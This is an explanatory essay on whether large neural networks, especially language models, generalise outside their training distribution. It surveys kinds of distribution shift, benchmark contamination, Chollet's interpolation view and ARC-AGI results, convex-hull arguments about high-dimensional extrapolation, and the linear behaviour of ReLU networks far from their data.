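# Do large machine-learning models generalise beyond their training distribution?

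## What it means to generalise beyond the training data

Generalisation, in machine learning, is good performance on inputs that were not in the training data. Every useful model generalises a little, since one that did not would be just a table of stored answers. People disagree about whether neural networks, especially large language models, also do well on inputs and tasks unlike their training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD). Large language models are the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, and they write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

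The question matters in practice because models are rarely used under the same conditions they were trained in. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) gives the examples of a medical model moved to another hospital, a vision system given a new camera, and a language model that encounters new laws, tools and users.

### Fitting a function to examples

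A model is a function that takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x). Its adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine which prediction goes with which input. Training begins with examples, each a pair of an input and the desired output. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is, and an algorithm changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average loss. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses the example of a network that recognises cats. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a list of 784 numbers, and the output is the probability that the picture shows a cat. In the most common type of network, the resulting function consists of many flat pieces joined at kinks. Freeborn concludes that neural networks are, taken literally, sophisticated curve fitters, though this description leaves open what a fitted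 curve can do.

A low loss on the training examples is little evidence that a large network will generalise, because it can memorise them. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but the same kind of network generalised well when the labels were real. Researchers therefore hold back part of the data from training and judge the model by its loss on this test set.

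Language models work the same way, with text as the data. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input is the sequence of tokens so far and the desired output is the token that actually came next, so the text supplies its own answers. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 about 4.6. Over a whole sequence the losses add up, which Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, write as

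L = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

This formula does not depend on how the model arrived at its probability. Memorising a famous sentence lowers the loss, and so does learning the rules of grammar or arithmetic.

### Three kinds of new input

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. Classical learning theory covers the case where new examples come from the same distribution, as in a held-out test set. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate its best-known result, which Blumer and colleagues proved in the 1980s. For any chosen error rate ε, given enough training examples, it is very likely that every function in a class that fits them all will err on at most a fraction ε of new ones. The number of examples needed grows with the flexibility of the class and with 1/ε. Modern networks are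 so flexible that this number far exceeds the amount of data they are trained on, so the theorem does not explain their success even on ordinary test sets. It also does not apply when the new examples come from a different distribution.

To see what "beyond the training data" can mean, suppose someone fits a network to 1,000 points on a curve, all with x between 0 and 1 but only ten with x above 0.9.

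A query at x = 0.5 is new only in that no training point sits exactly there; hundreds lie on either side. A held-out test measures how well the network does on queries like this one.

A query at x = 0.95 is possible but rare under the training distribution. If users ask about inputs above 0.9 much more often, this is a density shift, where the same inputs can occur but with different frequencies. Errors in that region would barely affect the held-out error rate, because only 1% of test points come from it. Suppose the network errs on 0.1% of the training distribution and all its errors lie above 0.9. It is then wrong on 10% of queries in that region, and if half of all queries come from there, its overall error rate rises from 0.1% to 5%.

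A support shift moves queries outside the support, which is the set of inputs the training distribution can produce. Suppose the training points lie on the line y = x, with no inputs above x = 1. The points fit that line, but they fit equally well a function that follows it up to x = 1 and then turns down along y = 2 − x. Both functions would score perfectly on a held-out test from the same distribution, but at x = 3, outside the support, the line gives 3 and the other function gives −1. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, therefore distinguish "density generalization" from "support generalization" and test them separately.

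More training data can make up for a shift towards queries at 0.95, but not for a shift to queries at 3. Aaronson and colleagues measure a shift by ρ, the smallest ratio of an event's probability in training to its probability in use, taken over all events that make up at least a fraction ε of use. They prove that the classical guarantee still holds if the number of examples grows by roughly a factor of 1/ρ. If half the queries are above 0.9, ρ is 1/50, so about fifty times the data (somewhat more, because of a logarithm) restores the guarantee. If at least a fraction ε of queries falls at 3, ρ is zero and no amount of data is enough. Zhao gives a simple proof of the underlying point. If two possible truths differ only in a region that the training data never reach, both produce the same training data. A learning method that has only those data must then return the same model in both cases,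 and that model is wrong in at least one of them.

Importance weighting, the usual correction for a shift in density, also fails outside the support of the training data. It multiplies the loss on each training example by the ratio of that example's probability in use to its probability in training. In the earlier example, each of the ten points above 0.9 would count fifty times and the others about half, but there is no training point at 3 to reweight. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that in such cases the reweighted loss always understates the true one. They also tried importance weighting on toy data spread over four squares, with training data from only the two on the left. It did well on one version of the task and failed completely on another, depending on what the data outside the support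 looked like.

Not every input outside the support is hard. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that all happen to have a red top-left pixel. A photograph with a yellow pixel in that corner is strictly outside the support, but nobody seriously expects the classifier to fail on it. The classical theorems cannot explain why it would succeed, so the explanation has to come from the method's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well.

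If the curve itself changes after training, even the answer at 0.5 becomes wrong. Zhao classifies this as concept shift, where the rule connecting inputs to outputs has changed. A language model that recites a law as it stood before an amendment has outdated information, which is a different defect from failing to generalise.

In everyday use, "interpolation" means prediction between known data points and "extrapolation" means prediction beyond them. Authors put the boundary in different places, and Freeborn blames the lack of shared terms for much of the confusion in the debate. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) puts it at the edge of the support. Others put it at the edge of the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the training points, or at the edge of the data manifold, a curved surface of lower dimension near which real data are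 thought to lie. These boundaries can differ even in one dimension. If the training points lie only below 0.4 and above 0.6, a query at 0.5 is outside the support but inside the convex hull, since it lies between known points.

### Why the line is hard to draw for a language model

The limits of the training data are harder to find for a language model than for a fitted curve, because the model learns from different data in several stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. The data at this stage therefore change as the model changes.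 Zhao warns that heavy optimisation can push a model towards responses unlike any that human raters compared.

In-context learning happens after training. The user puts examples or instructions in the prompt, and the model does the task they describe with no change to its weights. Zhao compares such a prompt to a tiny dataset from the new distribution, which can point the model to the right rule or, if the examples are badly chosen, to the wrong one. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies generalisation to tasks that were absent from training, whereas the older literature mostly studies generalisation to new inputs.

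The novelty of an input is hard to measure. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty tokens, so almost any prompt of a few sentences is new in the sense that nobody has written exactly those words before. This sense is clearly too weak, because language models routinely handle new phrasings and misspellings. The blogger shash42 concludes in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that generalisation is better treated as a continuous spectrum than as a yes-or-no property.

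Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, strictly define a prompt as out-of-distribution (OOD) when it has probability zero under the training distribution. In their artificial language, every sentence is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, so "abaa" is clearly OOD because no sentence begins that way. Web text contains typing errors, spam and gibberish, so it is hard to name a string that could never appear in it. For real language models, "out-of-distribution" therefore usually has to mean "very improbable", and someone then has to work out how improbable.

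Outsiders mostly cannot measure how far a test question lies from a model's training data. Voigt and colleagues point out that the training data of leading models, often including those with downloadable weights, are secret or opaque, and that nobody can measure this distance without the data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests, for example, that the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier "may be unlikely in the training data" and may cause certain models to err. Nobody can confirm that the question is unlikely without seeing the data.

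When training sets are very large and secret, test questions or close copies of them can end up in the training data, a problem called contamination. A contaminated test partly measures memory rather than generalisation. Al-Lawati and colleagues consider contamination nearly inevitable now that developers use almost all the text they can find. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues wrote a private set of problems closely modelled on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and found accuracy up to 13% lower on the new set for some families of models. Keeping tests private avoids contamination but makes results harder for others to check. Replacing the questions every few months also helps, but makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

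Verbatim copies of test items in training data are easier to find than reworded ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that match a test item in content but not in wording. The search was possible because the developers of the language model Olmo 3 publish its training data. The researchers searched all the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the competition site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

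Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned models on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Olmo 3's accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the half it had not trained on. Scores on the untrained half still rose by 10 to 11 points when duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimate for real training data. Scores on a related test stayed flat, so they call the gain shallow generalisation, meaning that the models had improved at this test but not at the underlying skill. The flat score is weak evidence, since Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the related test to begin with. The researchers also define duplicates broadly, counting any training item that poses a more general version of the test problem or supplies its key idea. One MBPP exercise, for example, asks for a function that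 flattens a nested list, and any decent programming course would contain a duplicate of it by this definition. No one has shown how similar a training item must be to a test question to count as contamination rather than ordinary learning.

### Two meanings of "extrapolate"

In the sense discussed so far, a model extrapolates from its training data to a new input. Researchers also extrapolate from small models to large ones, and people arguing about AI often conflate the two. To extrapolate across model sizes, researchers use scaling laws, which are smooth empirical relations between a model's loss and its size, the amount of training data or the computation used in training. A typical scaling law has the form L = L₀ + a·C⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is the computation, and L₀, a and b are constants. Developers train a series of small models, fit the constants to the results, and predict the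 loss of a model many times larger before paying to train it.

The loss in a scaling law is normally measured on held-out text from the training distribution, so even a perfectly accurate forecast of it doesn't establish how the larger model will handle inputs from outside that distribution. A model might also handle unfamiliar tasks well without anyone having predicted it. The forecast is itself an extrapolation, because the law's constants were fitted to smaller models. Zhao notes that a scaling law may summarise past results without giving a complete causal mechanism, which leaves doubt about how long the curve will hold.

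There are three main views on how models generalise. The first is that they work only near their training data. The second is that practically every prediction in a space of hundreds of dimensions is extrapolation, so staying close to the data cannot explain why models succeed. The third is that models generalise well beyond their data, but the data do not determine in which direction. The dispute over emergent abilities concerns researchers' own extrapolations from small models to large ones. Researchers disagree about whether large models suddenly gain abilities that smaller ones lack, or only appear to because of how the tests are scored.

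## The view that models work only near their training data

The best-known defender of this view is François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras and designed ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests meant to be unlike anything in a model's training data. In the 2025 edition of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet argues that neural networks generalise by interpolating between training examples, so they work on inputs close to those examples and fail on others. He uses "interpolation" to mean moving along the data manifold, not averaging raw inputs.

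### The manifold hypothesis

A large network can memorise random labels, so its success with real labels needs explaining. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet attributes this success mostly to the data. There are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels if each pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, and only a tiny fraction of them look like handwritten digits. But the images that do are connected. A slightly altered 3 is still a 3, and any digit can be changed gradually into any other through images that all look like digits.

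A set with this structure is a manifold, a surface that looks flat up close. According to the manifold hypothesis, all natural data, including faces, voices and language, lie on such surfaces. The pixel-by-pixel average of two digit images is usually not a digit, because the straight line between them leaves the surface, while a path along the surface passes only through digits.

The number of dimensions determines how many examples a network needs. If ten evenly spaced points cover a line, a square needs a hundred at the same spacing, and the 784-dimensional space of pixels needs 10⁷⁸⁴. No dataset could cover that space, but one could cover a surface with a few dimensions.

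Training gradually fits a smooth function to the examples. Chollet compares the data to a crumpled sheet of paper and training to uncrumpling it. A network trained for long enough would memorise every example, but before that its function roughly follows the surface on which the data lie. At that stage, the network can handle a new digit, for example, by its position among the known ones. This works only where the examples are dense, and Chollet warns readers never to expect more than "crude interpolation between its training samples" from a deep learning model.

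### A database of small programs

Text has no obvious surface of this kind, since no word lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", but a language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and there are points between vectors. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet starts from Word2Vec, a 2013 Google system that gave nearby vectors to words that often occur together. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". Adding one fixed vector therefore worked as a function from male nouns to female ones, although nobody had trained the system to do this.

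A Transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, can store far more complicated functions, such as one that rewrites a poem in the style of Shakespeare. Chollet calls these functions vector programs and describes a large model as an "interpolative" database that holds millions of them alongside its facts. The prompt serves as an address in this database, so a request to explain list sorting in the voice of a pirate retrieves some knowledge about sorting and then runs a style program on it. Replacing "pirate" with "buccaneer" changes the address slightly, and the answer changes slightly too. Users can also reach points between the stored ones. Chollet attributes generalisation to the points that hold correct answers nobody put there, and hallucination to those that hold nonsense.

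On this account even in-context learning is retrieval, because the examples in a prompt only select a program that the model already has. In *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a 2024 interview with Chollet, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a case that is hard for this view to explain. Google had given its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and a dictionary for a language that had fewer than 200 speakers and was not in the pretraining data, and the model could then translate into it. The model cannot have retrieved the words or the rules from its weights. It may well have retrieved the general skill of applying a grammar book, since the web has a lot of text about other languages. But if a stored program can take in a whole new language and work with it, most people would not call that looking something up.

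### Local and extreme generalisation

Chollet calls what neural networks do local generalisation, which means handling variations that the training data cover densely, such as a cat photographed from a new angle. The next level, broad generalisation, means coping with unforeseen situations within one domain, like a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The highest, extreme generalisation, means adapting to a situation unlike any before with little or no new data, which he thinks people do all the time.

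Chollet illustrates the gap with a Moon landing. A network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn the right settings, while engineers work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts. The comparison leaves out the centuries of other people's experiments that the engineers draw on. Patel made a similar point about mathematics, which children learn through years of drill. Chollet agreed that reasoning needs a stock of remembered building blocks. He thinks the important question is whether someone faced with a new problem can assemble those blocks into a new program on the spot, or can only retrieve an old program and fill in new values. He told Patel that language models only retrieve old programs, and that this is enough for the school problems in GSM8K.

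François Chollet's main evidence is that scaling up models barely improved their scores on the first version of his ARC-AGI puzzles. Between 2019 and 2025, by his estimate, models with pretraining alone grew about 50,000-fold, but their scores rose from 0% to only around 10%. Scores on most other tests rose sharply, which he attributes to memorisation being useful on those tests. ARC-AGI is a fair test of his view because he published the puzzles before most of those models existed.

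### Why addition is a hard case

A smooth function suits perception, where similar inputs should usually get similar answers. But in arithmetic, changing an input by one can change every digit of the answer. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. Chollet writes that a Transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums gets nearly all of them right but never learns to carry, so it still makes occasional mistakes when it estimates answers from sums it has seen. He also says a network trained to sort five numbers needs complete retraining to sort ten, while a few lines of ordinary code sort a list of any length.

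Smoothness alone cannot be the obstacle, though. Let s be the sum of the two digits in a column plus any carry from the right. The carry into the next column is

c = max(0, s − 9) − max(0, s − 10),

and the digit to write down is s − 10c. When s is 9 the carry is 0, when s is 10 it is 1, and when s is 19 it is 10 − 9 = 1. This function is continuous, it consists of two of the kinked pieces that ordinary networks use, and it is exactly right for every possible column. A network with one copy per column would add without error. Chollet concedes the general point, that a continuous function with enough parameters can contain a discrete program. His objection is that for most tasks the network would have to be unreasonably large, or training would not find the solution. That may be so, but it is a claim about training, and only experiments can settle it.

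A network with a fixed number of layers can work through only so many columns of arithmetic. A loop avoids this limit, and Chollet grants that recurrent networks are slightly less limited because they apply the same step repeatedly. A language model that writes out its working also runs a loop, because each column it writes becomes part of the input for the next.

Once a model has learned the exact rule for addition, a new sum's distance from the training sums no longer matters. A forty-digit sum may not resemble any sum in the data, but each of its columns is one of only 200 cases (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry). A defender of the view could say that all 200 cases were in the data, so the model never left it. That's true, but "near the training data" would then include infinitely many sums that nobody has written down.

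### Whether anyone can tell in advance what is near

Jeremy Howard, who co-developed one of the first pretrained language models in 2018 and teaches the fast.ai course, argued for a looser version of this view on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* in March 2026. He thinks models cannot work well outside their training distribution, but that the distribution is so large, and its parts can be combined in so many ways, that nobody knows yet where the limits are. He has a model type about 90% of his new code, but says that in his research he sees models go from brilliant to missing the most basic premises several times a day. He takes this as a sign that the work has moved outside the training data, and compares it to a curve fitted to points on a page, which veers off in odd directions beyond the last point.

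One of Howard's examples is a C compiler that the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude write in the programming language Rust. Anthropic considered the work independent because Claude had no access to any compiler's source code while writing it. Howard replies that the training data contained many copies of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. He says the new compiler also repeats a design decision that LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, now considers a mistake and that nobody else has made. A shared oddity like that is good evidence of copying in that part of the code, but little evidence either way about the rest.

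Howard's version predicts very little. If everything that can be made by combining human texts is inside the distribution, it is hard to name a task that is outside, and the only sign that a model has left the distribution is that it fails. Howard also reported mathematicians' opinion that the Paul Erdős problems AI had solved by then needed only a mixture of closely related known results. Two months later AI disproved an Erdős conjecture that had been open for 80 years, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library have confirmed the proof. One could call these results combinations too, but then Howard's view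 no longer sets any visible limit on what models can do in mathematics.

This view would be easier to test if researchers could measure nearness before seeing the result. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022), which works on this problem, concludes that typical networks seem to interpolate, and that good generalisation is linked to operating well in that regime. This supports Chollet, at least for the networks in that study. But outsiders cannot repeat the measurement on the leading language models, whose training data are secret.

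Chollet's own examples also show that closeness in wording is the wrong measure. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The web has many copies of the trick question with equal weights, and the altered version differs by a single number. So a model can fail because it has no stored program close to the task, or because it has a very close one that gives the wrong answer. Either explanation is easy to give after a failure, but neither can be used to predict which small changes a model will handle. The relevant distance would be between the program a task needs and the programs the model has stored, and nobody knows how to measure that for a large model.

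Chollet designed ARC-AGI to get around this problem. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so its novelty is built in before any model tries it. When Patel asked what would change his mind about language models, Chollet said he would need to see many cases where a model adapts on the fly to a task that is truly new relative to its training data. He added that a high score that came from training on millions of similar puzzles would still count as memory.

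### Adaptation at test time and Chollet's later position

In the same 2024 interview, Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% on ARC-AGI within a year. That December, OpenAI's o3 model reached 88% using a very large amount of computation. Chollet accepted the result, and *Deep Learning with Python* describes o3 as the first AI model to show signs of "genuine fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to handle problems for which one has no ready-made solution. He credits test-time adaptation, in which a system learns or searches while it works on a problem. It may briefly train on a puzzle's examples, or search through many lines of reasoning or candidate programs.

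He had already told Patel that the best approach using language models at the time dropped to 1 or 2% without extra training on each test puzzle, and that this kind of active adaptation was the important missing part, so he had not made the point up to save his theory.

Chollet therefore holds that such systems have left the old paradigm and that his criticism of static models still stands. But there is a good case that they extend the old paradigm. When a model reasons at length, its weights usually stay fixed and every token still comes from the same kind of fitted curve. The difference is that the model's output is repeatedly fed back in as input, and training has rewarded the model for using this well. Each step might be plain interpolation while the whole chain reaches something new, much as the 200 possible cases for a single column are enough to add numbers of any length. On both readings,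 a single step might still work only near the training data, but that no longer describes the whole system well.

Chollet has since given models a little more credit but kept the core of the view. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that a system which passes the first ARC-AGI has "non-zero fluid intelligence", though passing shows little about how close it is to a human. In a talk that June, *The ARC Prize & How We Get to AGI*, he described what he thinks is still missing. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he wants to combine two kinds of abstraction: recognising things that look alike, which deep learning does well, and recognising things that share an exact structure, which programs capture. A neural network would suggest a few promising building blocks, and a symbolic search would then assemble them into a program for the task. The search needs this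 guidance because the number of possible programs grows far too fast to check them all. His research lab, Ndea, is trying to build such a system.

Later in 2025, Chollet wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". In March 2026 he told an interviewer, in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, that models have more knowledge than a person but "very low ability to recombine" it when faced with something new. In his textbook, he had written that the older, static models had "zero ability" to do so.

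That same month he appeared on Lightcone, a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator, to discuss replacing neural networks with compact symbolic programs. According to Summify's summary of the episode, he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, around the sixth or seventh version of his test, and thinks its code might be fewer than 10,000 lines long. By AGI he means a system that can master any new skill quickly from very little data. According to the summary, he also attributes the success of coding agents partly to automatic checks such as unit tests, which give training a clear reward, and not necessarily to greater fluid intelligence. His forecast is therefore consistent with his doubts about curve fitting.

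### Which of the failures have lasted

Some of the failures in the textbook are already out of date. Chollet says that developers have fixed how models answer the question about steel and feathers. He argues that this proves little, because more than 25,000 people work full time on writing better answers to prompts that models get wrong, and models fail again when a fixed prompt is changed slightly. If he is right, a correct answer to any published example is weak evidence of progress, and only tests with new questions can show it.

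Models have since improved on fresh questions too. According to the textbook, o3 scored in the low double digits on the second version of ARC-AGI. In December 2026, four teams passed 85% on that version's private puzzles, which Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, attributes to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. The third version consists of small video games without instructions, and Chollet said in March 2026 that models were lost in them. By September, one model had scored 62.7% using a setup that let it carry its own notes forward, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The textbook also claims that a language model is "helpless" without a direct equivalent in its training data, which does not fit well with models' mathematical results in 2026 unless "direct equivalent" is read very loosely.

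The claim about arithmetic is harder to judge. Chollet says the best language models add numbers correctly about 70% of the time, but he doesn't specify which models or how long the numbers were. He also exempts models that can run code to get the answer, which coding agents now do routinely.

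## The view that every prediction in high dimensions is extrapolation

Chollet's account requires new inputs to lie between old ones in some sense. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in the ordinary geometric sense they almost never do. A point x lies between the training points x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them,

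x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N,

where no weight λ is negative and the weights add up to 1. All such averages together form the convex hull. For points on a page, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero and colleagues call a prediction interpolation if the input falls inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolation otherwise. They conclude that with more than about 100 dimensions and any realistic amount of data, interpolation practically never happens. Since networks do very well on many such tasks, extrapolation in this sense cannot be what makes them fail.

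An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that when data have many intrinsic dimensions, a model must extrapolate even to new examples from the training distribution.

### How many points it takes to surround a new one

In high dimensions, most of the volume of a solid lies close to its surface. If a d-dimensional ball has radius 1, the share of its volume within distance r of the centre is rᵈ. On a disc, 81% of the area lies within nine tenths of the radius. In 30 dimensions that share is about 4%, and in 100 dimensions it is about 0.003%.

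Points near the surface of a high-dimensional ball are hard to surround with training points. In 100 dimensions, half the ball's volume lies more than 99.3% of the way from the centre to the surface. A flat slice through a new point at that distance, at right angles to the line from the centre, cuts off a cap containing about one part in 10⁹⁵ of the volume. If the cap contains no training points, all the training points lie on the other side of the slice, and so does every weighted average of them, which puts the new point outside their convex hull.

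Balestriero and colleagues quantify this with a 1988 theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. They state that, as d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the convex hull of N training points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. The threshold is about 1,100 points for d = 30 and about 10¹³ for d = 100. The second figure is ten million times the size of ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million labelled photographs.

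Only the half of this statement about 0 is correct. The 1988 theorem concerns a different event, that at least one point in the sample lies inside the hull of all the others. That starts to happen at a sample size of around 2^(d/2), when any particular new point is still almost certainly outside the hull. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives the threshold for a single new point, which Pivovarov had proved earlier. It is roughly d^(d/2), or about 10²² points for d = 30 and 10¹⁰⁰ for d = 100. The threshold also depends on the shape, and for a solid cube it is only about 2.14ᵈ, or some 8 billion points for d = 30 and 10³³ for d = 100. The mistake doesn't weaken the argument of Balestriero and colleagues, since the correct numbers make interpolation even rarer than they thought.

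### Curved data and learned features

Real images do not fill a ball evenly, and the manifold hypothesis holds that they lie on a surface of only a few dimensions. Even then, the number of images needed to surround most new ones depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data, not on the dimension of the surface. Balestriero and colleagues tested this on artificial data, estimating the chance of interpolation from 500,000 random trials for each setting. In one setting, the data lay on a single bent line that wound through a space of d dimensions. One number was enough to locate a point on the line, but the number of points needed still grew exponentially with d. In another, the data lay in a flat four-dimensional slice of a larger space, and enlarging the space made no difference.

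A circle shows why curvature matters. Put 1,000 evenly spaced training points on a circle of radius 1. Their convex hull is a polygon with 1,000 sides, and any new point on the circle lies outside it, by at most 0.000005. Even with a million training points, every new point would lie outside the hull. But a network that had learned the first 1,000 points would still predict accurately between them.

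Photographs show the same pattern as the bent line. Balestriero and colleagues took three image collections and reduced each image to either a small central patch or a blurred, shrunken copy. As they increased the number of pixels, the share of test images inside the convex hull of the training images fell exponentially, and it was negligible long before they reached the full image.

They then tested the features inside a network, since one could argue that interpolation happens there rather than among raw pixels. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, turns each picture into 512 numbers, called features, before it chooses a label. Using a copy trained on ImageNet, they picked some of these features at random and checked how many ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 10 features 90% did, with 20 features 26%, and with 30 features 1%. Any point inside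 the hull on all 512 features is also inside it on any selection of them, so the share for the full set can't be higher.

### Whether the feature results answer Chollet

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet uses "interpolation" to mean moving along the data manifold, not along a straight line between images. A new point on the circle that falls outside the polygon lies on the arc between two neighbours, so it counts as interpolation by his definition, though it is extrapolation by the other. The pixel results therefore do not affect his claim.

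The feature results come closer to refuting it, but they don't do so either. A surface can be curved in feature space just as it can in pixel space, and the hull test then fails for the same reason. Balestriero and colleagues also repeated the ImageNet measurement with a ResNet-18 that had random weights, and got 91%, 30% and 3%, almost the same as with the trained network. Hull membership in these features therefore depends very little on what the network learned from ImageNet. Since an untrained network can't classify the images, this is good evidence for their claim that the hull is a poor guide to performance, but it also means that the hull results are no evidence about how a trained network gets its answers.

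Bonnasse-Gahot tried to measure position on the learned surface itself. He trained small networks, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer, to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. He then trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the 128 units' outputs into a few numbers and rebuilds them, and passed the rebuilt values to the classifier. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and better classifiers needed fewer. In the space of these few numbers, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

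On its own this is weak evidence for interpolation, because in a few dimensions a hull around tens of thousands of points contains nearly everything. Even with ten features from the untrained ResNet-18, 91% of the images were inside. Compression can also make points look as if they lie among others when they don't. Balestriero and colleagues used eight standard methods to flatten the corners of a high-dimensional cube into two-dimensional pictures. No corner of the cube lies in the hull of the others, but in the pictures many appeared to lie among the rest. Bonnasse-Gahot partly addresses this problem by showing that the classifier still works on values rebuilt from the compressed numbers, which means those numbers keep the information the classifier uses.

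His more useful result is that the network was more likely to classify a test image correctly the closer that image was to its nearest training image. When he used 16 numbers, only about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so he could check whether being inside mattered too. It did little to predict whether the network would be right, and distance was a much better predictor. For some measures of distance, the pattern did not hold in the least accurate networks. All the test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment shows which ordinary test images are harder to classify but does not test the networks on new kinds of data.

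The two sides therefore agree about the hull more than the titles of their papers suggest. Freeborn thinks both are probably right, because most predictions are close to interpolation on the manifold and are also extrapolation by the hull definition. The two sides still disagree about what to call this and about how far from the training data a network keeps working.

Ordinary test images lie only a short way outside the convex hull of the training images. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), Roozbeh Yousefzadeh calculated how far the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, lie from the hull of its training images. The farthest was about 3,500 units away in pixel space, which is less than the average distance between two training images (4,838 units) and much less than the width of the hull (13,621 units). Random points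 would be much farther from the hull. The success of image classifiers shows that networks can extrapolate over distances like these, which is a much smaller claim than the title *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) suggests.

### What a network does far from its data

Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) are common, and their output eventually changes linearly as an input moves outward along a ray from the origin. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, z, and outputs max(0, z). Suppose the input is x = t·v, where v is a fixed direction and t keeps growing. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's sum is t(w·v) + b, where w holds its weights and b is its constant. This sum changes sign at most once as t grows. After the last sign change, every unit's output is either zero or linear in t, so the network's output is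 linear in t too. A deeper ReLU network is also linear on each of finitely many regions, and any ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the same effect in terms of the data. Training places the kinks where there are examples to fit, and none are needed beyond the last example. Its demonstration fits networks to y = x² for x between −3 and 3. More examples cut the error in that range by almost a factor of ten by moving the existing kinks to better places, while the number of kinks hardly changed. Suppose such a network fits the curve perfectly up to x = 3, where the slope is 6, then continues in a straight line. At x = 4 it gives 15 instead of 16, which may be close enough. At x = 10 it gives 51 instead of 100, and at x = 30 it gives 171 instead of 900, with nothing in the output to show that these answers are worse.

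The architecture of a ReLU network guarantees only that its predictions eventually become linear along any ray from the origin. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that after training by gradient descent, this happens almost immediately outside the training range. They trained plain ReLU networks on several curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range. The coefficient of determination (R²) was above 0.99 every time, across networks of different depths and widths. They also proved a version of this result for two-layer networks that are infinitely wide, an idealisation that makes the effect of training calculable. Along any ray, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, and its difference from that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray.

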